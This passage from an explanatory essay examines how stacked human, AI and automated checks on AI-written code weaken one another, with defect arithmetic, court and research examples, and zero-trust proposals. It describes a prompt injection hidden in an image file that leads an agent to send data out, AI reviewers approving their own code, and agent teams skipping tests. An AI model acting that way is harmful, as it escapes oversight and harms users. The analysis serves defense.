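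Reverts and quick fixes also miss problems that take months to appear. If customers noticed the double charge after three months and another team repaired it with a new change, neither measure would link the failure to the original forty lines. He et al. had no records of incidents or customer complaints, so they couldn't tell whether the missing human reviews would have caught much.

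## How successive checks weaken one another

How much a missing review matters depends on what the other checks catch. For a change that goes through three checks in a row, the expected number of escaped defects is

escaped defects = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *d*₃)

Here *N* is the number of changes, *p* is the share that contain a defect (at most one each, for simplicity), and each *d* is the detection rate of one check, measured on defects that earlier checks missed. Each term in brackets is therefore a miss rate.

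Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes with an AI assistant, and 10% of them are defective. Developers catch half of the defects when they read their own changes, reviewers catch 60% of those the developers miss, and automated tests catch 40% of those the reviewers miss. The vendor then improves the assistant, so that only 8% of changes are defective. Developers and reviewers notice the improvement and check less carefully. Developers now catch 30% and reviewers 45%, while the tests run as before. These figures are illustrative.

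| Defective changes | Original tool | Better tool, less careful people |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 80 |
| Left after the developers | 50 | 56 |
| Left after the reviewers | 20 | 31 |
| Left after the tests (escaped) | 12 | 18 |

More defects escape with the better tool because the effects of the two lapses multiply. If only the developers or the reviewers had relaxed their checks, about 13 defects would have escaped. With both groups relaxing, the assistant's defect rate would have to fall to about 5.2%, roughly half its original level, to bring the number back to 12.

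The reviewers might not notice anything wrong. They would find about 25 defects instead of 30, a drop they would also expect if the tool had improved, even though slightly more defects were reaching them. The only warning would be that the tests caught 12 defects instead of 8.

### Defects that several checks miss

A reviewer who catches 60% of the bugs in fresh code may catch far fewer of those left over after the developer has removed the obvious ones. Suppose two checks each miss a share *q* of all defects when tested separately. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss *q*² of the defects. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

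*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If each check misses 40% of defects (*q* = 40%), two independent checks both miss 16%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 28%. The second check still catches 60% of all defects, but only 30% of those the first check missed. The formula for escaped defects should use the 30% figure.

A correlation that high can arise without anyone relaxing or even knowing about the other check. Suppose half of all defects are obvious and half are subtle, and each check misses 5% of the obvious ones and 75% of the subtle ones. Each check then misses 40% of all defects, and about 28% of defects get past both.

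The double charge in the payments example is a subtle defect of this kind, since the developer, her colleague and the assistant's tests all missed the same case. A third person reading the same forty lines might add little, whereas someone with a list of past payment failures could find the problem quickly. (Two AI models can share blind spots too.)

Misses can also be negatively correlated, if each check is strong where the other is weak. At a correlation of −0.5, two checks that each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 4%. But showing one check's results to the next person can raise the correlation. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from an AI's review mostly commented on lines it had already flagged.

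### Why people do less when others also check

A check is worth less to the person doing it if someone else will catch most of the same errors. In the earlier example, a review costs $15 and catches 60% of errors, each of which would cost the company $1,000. If 5% of changes are faulty, the review prevents an average loss of $30, so it is worth doing. But if another reviewer will independently catch 60% of the errors this one misses, the review prevents an average loss of only $12, which is less than it costs.

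The average cost per change, counting both reviews and errors, depends on how many people check:

| Who checks | Reviews | Errors that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| One reviewer | $15 | $20 | $35 |
| Both reviewers | $30 | $8 | $38 |

The company does best with one reviewer. Either reviewer would be right to skip the check if the other were certain to do it. But if each assumes without asking that the other will check, nobody does, which is the worst outcome for the company.

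Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when people's contributions duplicate each other. A second reviewer of code written by a good AI assistant may face all three conditions.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing among people working with a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot arm had inspected their boards first, and showed them red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. They had placed the marks themselves, around every defect in the first 240 images but only 19 of the 24 in the last 80.

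The images stayed blurred except where a student moved a small window over them, so the researchers could record how much of each board students examined and for how long. The two groups hardly differed on either measure. Both uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image to 11. But students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

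Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, because the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07.

Social loafing may not be the cause either. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout the session, while those with the robot had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the students with the robot might have done worse even if they felt fully responsible for the result. Students in both groups said they felt responsible and had worked hard.

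If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together caught about 93% of the defects in the last 80 images, compared with about 80% over the whole experiment for students working alone. Any loss of attention reduced the benefit of having two checks but didn't eliminate it.

A second person may not help catch an automated system's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions when other information contradicted them. If each person missed 40% of unflagged problems, two people checking independently would both miss only 16%, so the crew members can't have been checking independently. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions,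 but not how often they missed unflagged problems.

People don't always put in less effort when they share checking with someone else. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier experiments found no social loafing among people whose partner was only moderately reliable, and people with a poor partner sometimes worked harder to compensate. If the same is true of AI tools, reviewers are most likely to reduce their effort when the tool is good.

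### When adding a check helps

An organization worried about defects getting past its checks may add another check. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a backup can make a system less reliable, and he described three ways this can happen. The article was about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

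One risk of adding a backup is that it may itself cause a failure that disables everything else. In an extract reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of aircraft engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, which is far higher than in reality, the chance of losing the aircraft would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine raises the risk of a destructive failure by more than it lowers the risk of all the engines failing separately. A review tool with permission to edit code could cause a similar problem if it inserted a faulty fix after everyone else had finished reviewing the code.

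Sagan also argued that people take bigger risks when they have a backup. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather caused two rubber seals in a booster rocket to fail. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold affected both seals, so the backup was least dependable when the first seal was most likely to fail. Other scholars explain the decision differently, for example by arguing that NASA had come to treat the risk as acceptable under its own procedures. A software team could make the same mistake by merging riskier changes because it expects an AI reviewer and a set of tests to catch any errors.

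His remaining argument is that guards shirk when they know that others are on duty. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this argument depends on the amount of shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried gentler versions in which each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. Applied to reviewers who miss defects independently of one another, the three versions give these detection rates for the whole group:

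| Reviewers | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps in every column, even though everyone puts in less effort. A third makes things slightly worse in Sagan's version but better in the others. Bunn found the collapse to zero implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but he had no data on which curve was right. He recommended realistic tests, such as mock attacks, to find out.

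Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, shirking by itself wasted resources but didn't make security worse. Security declined when extra guards also raised the risk of infiltrators, and shirking made the decline steeper. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it doesn't show how much real guards or reviewers shirk.

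A team can use the formula for escaped defects to work out how good a new check has to be. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of defects when working alone but only 45% once a second reviewer joins. The first reviewer's miss rate rises from 40% to 55%, so the second must catch at least 27% of the remaining defects to match the original result (0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40). A second reviewer who reads the same lines with the same assumptions might not catch that many, but one who looks for different problems, such as security holes or failures at the bank's end, has a better chance.

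### Citations that nobody checked

A lawsuit in Los Angeles shows how several competent people can each leave a check to someone else. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jackie Lacey sued her insurer in federal court over its handling of a claim. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master for a dispute over documents the insurer was withholding. Wilner's sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025) and the lawyers' sworn declarations attached to it describe what went wrong.

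On April 7, 2025, Wilner asked both sides for an additional brief. Two days later, Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George who was preparing for a trial in another matter, emailed an outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He had researched it with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and with Google's Gemini. He hadn't checked the citations, and he didn't tell his colleagues that he had used AI.

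The associate turned the outline into a brief. He did further research on Westlaw and verified the cases he found there. He didn't verify Copeland's, because he had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards and believed that the citations were "already cite checked". The K&L Gates partner read the draft and gave general comments. He had no doubts about Copeland's citations either, and he presumed that someone would check them all before filing. Copeland's firm took charge of the filing. Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would check the citations.

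The brief reached Wilner on April 14. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, at least two of the cases didn't exist, and several quotations were made up. Wilner found the arguments persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up some of the cases to learn more. He couldn't find one of them, or a passage supposedly quoted from another, so he emailed the lawyers that afternoon.

About two hours later, they submitted a corrected version. Copeland had supplied replacements for the two citations, and the associate had confirmed them, but about half a dozen errors from the AI research remained. The K&L Gates partner later said he had thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had pointed out. Wilner had looked up only a few cases that interested him. Finding two errors in such a small sample was a reason to check the other citations, but the lawyers treated those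 errors as the only ones.

On April 15, Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and to review every citation. Three of them did so by April 18 and listed the errors. They found the bad citations within days once Wilner told them to look, so a careful person would have noticed them.

Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle". He threw out the briefs, refused the document requests they supported and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He didn't penalize any lawyer individually, since they had admitted their mistakes and apologized. He wrote that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order.

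The case offers little evidence about trust in approved tools. Copeland had recently come across CoCounsel in "a firm training", which suggests that his firm was at least open to it. But neither he nor Wilner stated whether Ellis George had approved any of the three tools. His colleagues trusted him and his firm, and they couldn't have relied on a tool's approval because they didn't know he had used AI.

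K&L Gates blocked its lawyers' access to tools like CoCounsel until they had completed training on the specific tool, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. AI-generated research still reached their work in an email from a trusted partner. A rule about which tools staff may use doesn't cover material that arrives from outside, so the recipient has to check the material itself.

### Relying on later checks

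People who produce work can rely on later checks, and reviewers can rely on earlier ones. Copeland sent unchecked citations partly because he expected others to check them. In the example with 1,000 changes and the original tool, 12 defects escape if the developers and reviewers all read the changes. If the developers stop reading their own changes because a reviewer will read them, 24 escape. If the reviewers also stop because they assume the developers have read the code, the tests are the only check left and 60 escape.

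Later checks can also make producers more careful. In the study of double inspection, the researchers expected the first inspector to keep working hard, because the second inspector could judge the quality of that work. A developer has a similar reason to get her code right if she knows that a colleague will read it closely and tell her about every mistake. This works only if the mistakes are traced back to her. If the colleague or an AI agent quietly fixes them, she may never learn that her own check has become less effective.

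AI developers face a version of this question when they decide how cautious a model should be. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude often have independent safeguards. Anthropic also thinks needless refusals have downsides, so it doesn't want Claude to turn down every request that somebody might conceivably abuse.

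This is the same reasoning as in the example of the two reviewers. If later safeguards stop 90% of the harm from a certain kind of request, they cut the expected harm from helping to a tenth, and helping may be the better choice. But the 90% has to hold for the requests Claude accepts, and those may also be the ones that look most innocent to the other safeguards. And if a business weakens its own filters because it expects Claude to refuse harmful requests, each is relying on the other, as the two law firms did.

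Anthropic's point about other safeguards concerns misuse and doesn't excuse careless work. The constitution's professional standards for Claude include doing careful work even if nobody will check it. A coding assistant that met this standard would look for the late reply from the bank whether or not it expected a reviewer to find the problem.

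## Automated checks: exemptions, AI reviewers and generated tests

A conventional automated check applies the same test to every change, however good the earlier ones were. It catches fewer errors only when someone changes its rules or the code contains a kind of error it can't detect. Approving a tool can lead to either. An administrator may exempt the tool's account from a check, and the team may use the same AI, or a similar one, to review the code and write the tests.

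### Rules about who submitted a change

The payments company requires an approving review and passing tests before a merge. GitHub calls a group of such rules a ruleset, and administrators can list accounts that may bypass it.

Copilot's coding agent originally couldn't comply with some rules, such as one requiring signed commits (saved changes with cryptographic proof of who made them), so GitHub disabled it wherever those rules applied. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) introduced a way to exempt the agent while keeping the rules for people. According to GitHub's current guidance, the agent can now sign its commits. A bypass granted because the agent couldn't sign commits is no longer needed, but it presumably stays in force until someone removes it.

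An ordinary bypass leaves prominent entries in the audit log. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes a new exemption that instead "silently skips enforcement", intended for trusted automation that makes many changes. Administrators can also exempt accounts from push protection, which blocks passwords and keys from entering the code. According to GitHub, this exemption covers all of an account's commits, so push protection won't stop an exempt bot from committing a password.

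Mintlify, which sells documentation software, tells customers to put its app on the bypass list if they want it to merge changes automatically. The app can then merge without a review or passing tests. Customers verify the setup by confirming that a human contributor still needs both. An error in a help page usually does less harm than a double charge, but the exemption covers any change the app's account submits, regardless of what the change does.

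Identity rules can also leave the tests in place. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's external software libraries, submits its updates as pull requests. One of GitHub's sample workflows approves any pull request whose author is Dependabot. Another automatically merges patch updates (small fixes) to one named library. GitHub advises projects that use tests to require a pass before merging. With that rule on, a failing test can still block a bad update that nobody has read.

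Nais' *Dependabot with auto-merge*, a guide for users of an application platform, documents broader criteria. Its workflow merges Dependabot's updates unless they raise a library's major version number, which by convention signals changes that may break other code. It merges even major updates to components of the project's own automated workflows. A library's maintainers choose its version numbers, so these rules rely on the maintainers' own description of how risky a change is. The guide gives no figures on how many faulty updates the workflow has let through.

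GitHub doesn't let its own coding agent, Copilot, merge pull requests or push changes straight to a project's default branch. The person who asked Copilot for a change can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it too.

By default, automated workflows, including tests, need a person's approval before they run on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step. Removing it is a security risk because workflows may have access to secrets, but the code is still tested, only sooner.

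All these safeguards depend on knowing which account belongs to an agent. Charlie Labs, a vendor of coding agents, warns that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person. The company recommends that only humans belong to the team whose approval counts, and that agents get no bypass rights.

### AI reviewers as gates

Copilot can also review code. Its reviews are only comments by default, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to count its approval toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can limit this to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels the approval. The payments company could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to the payments folder.

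A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The announcement about approvals mentions no exception for these pull requests, so an administrator who turned on both features might let Copilot supply the required approval for its own code. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the standards used to review it. GitHub recommends requiring specific teams to approve edits to the files containing these instructions.

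The value of an AI reviewer's approval depends on how many defects the reviewer catches. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had nine AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product in the test, found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that read Gemini's comments without testing it on known bugs could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

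The projects had merged all of these bugs, so any review at the time had missed them or let them through. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to what an AI reviewer adds after a human one than to the share of all defects it would catch. The results are also dated, since the strongest model was GPT-5.2 and the eight reviewers that Pereira and colleagues built couldn't run code or use tools. But the models may have seen some of the bugs and fixes in training, because both are public.

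*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested AI review tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review, on problems that human reviewers had raised. The tools found only about 40% of them. If they had replaced the human reviewers, most of these problems would have been missed, though the tools may have found others. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that existing review tools consistently missed many defects when the evidence emerged gradually through discussion and revision.

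Pereira and colleagues advise against letting AI reviewers decide what to merge. That is sensible for risky code, but an imperfect AI reviewer may be enough where errors are rare and cheap. Take the earlier example of a $15 human review and errors that cost $1,000 each, and suppose an AI has already caught a third of the errors and the person catches 60% of the rest. The human review then breaks even when the share of faulty changes is

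15 / (0.67 × 0.60 × 1,000) ≈ 3.7%

compared with 2.5% without the AI. If fewer changes than that are faulty, automatic approval is cheaper. If an error costs $20,000, as in the double-charge example, a human review is still worthwhile when only one change in about 530 is faulty.

To set such a limit well, companies would need to know how often automatically approved changes fail. The revert figures from the firm that He and colleagues studied don't measure this rate, because they cover all the firm's changes, not just those it approved automatically.

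### When the reviewer resembles the author

An AI reviewer might be more lenient toward code from its own model. This is hard to measure because a model's own answers may in fact be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how other models rank it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

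Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The models therefore seem to favor answers that resemble their own even when the source is hidden, so removing the assistant's name from a pull request would probably do little to reduce the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

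It's less clear whether models favor others from the same family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and LLaMA judges preferred smaller models from their own families slightly more than other judges did (by 3.8% and 2.6%), but the Qwen judge preferred the smaller Qwen model less (by 2.8%). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models that handle images as well as text. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

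An AI reviewer from another vendor avoids self-preference but may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. A second AI check may therefore add less protection as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this affects voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

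The best model was therefore wrong on 9.5% of questions, and every model was wrong on 1.6%. For about five in six of the best model's errors, another model had the right answer, but the majority could outvote it. If the same holds for code review, a company might catch more defects by sending a change to a person whenever any model objects, though it would also get more false alarms, especially from the weaker models. However, multiple-choice law questions are very different from code review, and choosing the same wrong answer isn't quite the same as missing the same bug.

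### Tests written by the assistant that wrote the code

Suppose the payments company requires a second confirmation for payments of $100 or more. The assistant misreads this as "more than $100" and writes a function and a test:

```python
def needs_confirmation(amount):
    return amount > 100

def test_needs_confirmation():
    assert needs_confirmation(150)
    assert not needs_confirmation(100)
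```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, but a customer can pay exactly $100 without confirming. A test written from the requirement would check for a confirmation at $100, so it would fail and expose the mistake.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write code for standard programming tasks and kept versions with faults that weren't too obvious. Tests that a model wrote later in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when the same model wrote tests in a new conversation where it saw only the task description.

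Common measures of test quality didn't reveal the difference. On average, the tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines of code in both cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to question and revise its tests, compared with 4,374 when it saw only the descriptions, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Tests written from the descriptions often used fewer inputs that triggered a fault, so they probably did better because their expected outputs were more often correct.

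Using a different model to write the tests may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models real bugs from established Java projects, so the models were reading errors they hadn't made. One faulty function was meant to compare two pieces of text but reported a mismatch when the same text was stored in different types of object. A model that read this code wrote a test expecting the mismatch. If someone later fixed the bug, the test would fail and might lead them to undo the fix.

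Zhao and colleagues got better results when they had the model describe what the code was supposed to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description while leaving the code in view wasn't enough. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that once a model had the code, also giving it the task description raised detection by only about two percentage points.

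Tests written from a description still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied both a description of the intended behavior and inputs that triggered the fault. The description may also be incomplete. For example, the developer's request for a payment retry may not mention late responses from the bank. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a person.

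### Teams of AI agents

The way work is divided among AI agents can also lead them to check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine, in which a manager gave each of eight coders one part of the program.

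The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data or discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. Across all models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

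Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams build a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against getting views. For both tasks, they tried several ways of making teams behave more like single agents. The table shows percentage-point gains over an ordinary team, averaged across five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the other.

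| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

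The recommender results are a reason not to rely on a safety lead alone. Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it also explained only 16% of the gap on that task, so the teams must have differed from single agents in other ways. A lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean there was a programming error, because the goals conflicted and a program that treated fewer patients also saved money. All the models were Anthropic's.

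The agents resembled the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm*, but a run of good results probably did not make them complacent, because the teams did worse on a single assignment. A company using a team of agents to build its payment software could make one agent responsible for testing the whole payment process, including what happens when the bank responds late, and let that agent change any part of the code.

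## Applying zero trust to machine-generated work

When an administrator exempts an approved tool's account from a check, that one decision covers everything the account submits from then on. Traditional networks have the same weakness. Once someone has logged in, other machines on the network accept most of their requests, so an attacker who gets past the login can move from one system to the next.

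Zero trust is the computer security field's response to this problem. Rose, Borchert and colleagues set out the standard version in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. They compare the older design to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as safe. Under zero trust, trust is "never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated".

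Four of their seven tenets matter most for AI tools:

- A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside.
- The system decides on access separately for each session and grants only the privileges the task needs. Permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another.
- The rules take account of current conditions, such as the software version on the requesting device, and can be stricter for more sensitive data.
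- The system keeps re-evaluating trust for as long as the access lasts.

Rose and colleagues suggest that a system still consider whether the requesting program is on a list of approved applications. The effect of approval depends heavily on how the system combines it with other information. Suppose a company gives a code change 40 points for coming from an approved tool, 30 for passing its tests and 30 for a clean security scan, and merges anything with at least 70. A change from the approved tool can fail the security scan and still be merged, while a change from any other tool can't be merged even if it passes both checks.

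Rose and colleagues describe such scores as one option. Another is a list of criteria, all of which a request must meet. They see advantages in scores for controlling access, because a score adapts quickly to new information. For code, a list is safer, because the tool's approval can't make up for a failed test.

### From access requests to artifacts

An organization can apply zero trust to AI output by treating each artifact as a request to do something, such as merge a code change, publish a report or send a payment. It then uses evidence about that artifact to decide whether to approve the request.

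The zero trust standard already covers part of this, because it applies to programs as well as people. An AI agent that tries to edit a company's code is a program requesting access to a resource. Ordinary zero trust checks can establish whether the agent's account is genuine and whether that account may edit the login folder.

Rose and colleagues apply zero trust to authentication (confirming who is asking) and authorization (deciding what they may do), not to whether an edit is correct. An employee with the right permissions can upload a spreadsheet full of mistakes without breaking any zero trust rule. A later NIST practice guide, developed with 24 collaborators, is also about access to resources. Requiring evidence of correctness therefore extends the standard, and an organization can't claim NIST's authority for that requirement.

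Timing also differs between network access and machine-generated work. A network can cut off a session as soon as something looks wrong. A company can revert a merge, but that doesn't undo double charges the code has already made or recall emails it has already sent. The company therefore needs more of the evidence before it decides whether to accept an artifact.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) applies zero trust to the approval of the tool. It proposes replacing forms and periodic audits with automated probes that keep checking how a company's AI systems are set up. The probes could detect a new AI system or a changed setting, but they are designed not to read source code or prompts, so they can't judge the output.

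### A change to login code

Suppose the payments company locks an account permanently after five wrong passwords in a row, and customers complain. A developer asks the approved assistant to make the lock expire after 15 minutes. The assistant's change does this, but also resets the count of wrong passwords whenever someone requests a password-reset email. An attacker could guess four times, request an email and guess four more times without ever triggering the lock.

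The company's merge system first confirms that the change came from the assistant's own account and that a named developer gave it the task. The assistant's approved status matters at this step because the company hasn't accepted the data terms of other tools.

The next step is to record the code's provenance: which model wrote it, what instructions the model was given, and which version of the code it started from. If the vendor replaces the model, the company can use this record to see which changes came from the new one, though not whether those changes are any good.

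The system then compares the scope of the change with the task. The assistant edited the login code and its tests, as expected. If it had also edited the payroll software, the system would stop the change and request an explanation. Because the change touches login code, it has to go through all the remaining checks.

The assistant's own tests pass, but they are weak evidence here. A tester who hasn't seen the code writes new tests from the requirement that after five wrong passwords in a row, nobody can try again for 15 minutes. (A model in a fresh conversation could also do this, as in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.) The tester tries things a customer might do between guesses, such as switching devices or requesting a reset email. The reset email test fails, so the change goes back to the assistant.

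After the assistant fixes the problem, a security scan looks for dangerous patterns and exposed passwords. The scan is a separate step because code can work as intended and still be insecure. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 4.3% to 6.0% of AI agents' working patches contained a vulnerability. The figure rose to 40.7% when an attacker added a malicious suggestion to the problem description.

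The engineer who owns the login system then reads the change and the test results, and takes responsibility for the outcome. She can also consider questions that the tests can't settle, such as whether 15 minutes is long enough.

The decision is mechanical. The system merges the change only if every required result exists and refers to the exact version it is about to merge. The assistant's fix created a new version, so the company has to run the earlier checks again.

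After the release, the company keeps monitoring the login system. If the lock works, an attacker gets at most five guesses every 15 minutes, or 480 a day. If the system accepts 3,000 guesses for one account in a day, the lock has failed, and the company can restore the old code while someone investigates. The company would also re-examine the login code if researchers found a vulnerability in a library the code uses.

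All this would be excessive for a spelling correction. If the same assistant changes "recieve" to "receive" on a help page, the system checks identity and provenance in the same way, confirms that only text in the help folder changed and that the page still displays, and merges the change without anyone reading it.

The earlier formula for when checking pays shows why the two changes need different treatment. If 1% of help-page changes contain a mistake that costs $20, a $15 review that catches 60% of mistakes prevents an average loss of 12 cents per change. If a flaw in the login code costs $50,000, the same review pays for itself when more than one change in 2,000 has a flaw.

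Rose and colleagues let access rules vary with the sensitivity of the data, and a company can likewise sort code changes by risk. It has to judge risk by what a change touches, because the tool may have written the description. A change called "Fix typo" that edits a login file should get the same checks as any other login change, and so should a one-letter correction to the web address where customers enter their passwords.

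### What a signature shows

A provenance record is useful only if nobody can alter it without detection, so software companies increasingly sign such records. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced or tested an artifact. Two widely used frameworks are in-toto, which provides a format for attestations, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines levels of protection for the software build process.

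An in-toto attestation is a signed claim about a file, for example that a certain build service produced it from a certain version of the code. It identifies the file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. To check the attestation, a program recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the attestation. If someone swapped the file after the build, the hashes won't match. The program must also verify the signature and confirm that the company accepts this kind of claim from this signer.

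The code that charges customers twice could pass all of this. Its attestation would correctly show that the approved assistant wrote it and that the company's own service built it. *Protocol-Driven Development* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that supply-chain provenance shows where an artifact came from but doesn't define which artifacts are acceptable. An attestation can also cover test results, but the assistant's two tests did pass, so a signed statement saying so would be true but wouldn't help.

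Similarly, knowing an agent's identity is not enough to tell whether an attacker is directing it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, study AI agents on shared scientific supercomputers. An agent there runs under a scientist's account and can open everything the scientist can. An attacker might hide instructions in the header of an image file in a shared folder. If the agent reads the file and follows them, it may send another project's data to an outside server. The login is genuine and the scientist has permission to open the files, so the usual checks find nothing wrong.

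Li and colleagues' system, AEGIS, gives each agent a task-based profile listing the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may move. A monitor on each machine keeps signed records of what the agent does. A central service compares these records with the profile and can suspend the job. In their tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they tried and raised no false alarms on normal work. The profiles alone detected 75% of the attacks, and detecting the others depended on recognizing known attack patterns.

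A profile like this would catch a coding assistant that edited the payroll software while working on the login page, but not the double charge, because the assistant made that mistake in the right file while doing its assigned job. The profiles can also be wrong, especially since AEGIS can have a language model write them from a task description.

### Admitting code on evidence

He and Yu propose that a company keep a precise set of rules, which they call a protocol, for each piece of software and treat the code as replaceable. Structural rules fix the form of the inputs and outputs. Behavioral rules describe what must always be true of the results. Operational rules limit what the code may do, such as which servers it may contact and how long it may take. The company admits code, whether a person or a machine wrote it, only if it satisfies all three kinds of rules and the checks leave a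 verifiable record. After release, monitors add signed observations to the same record.

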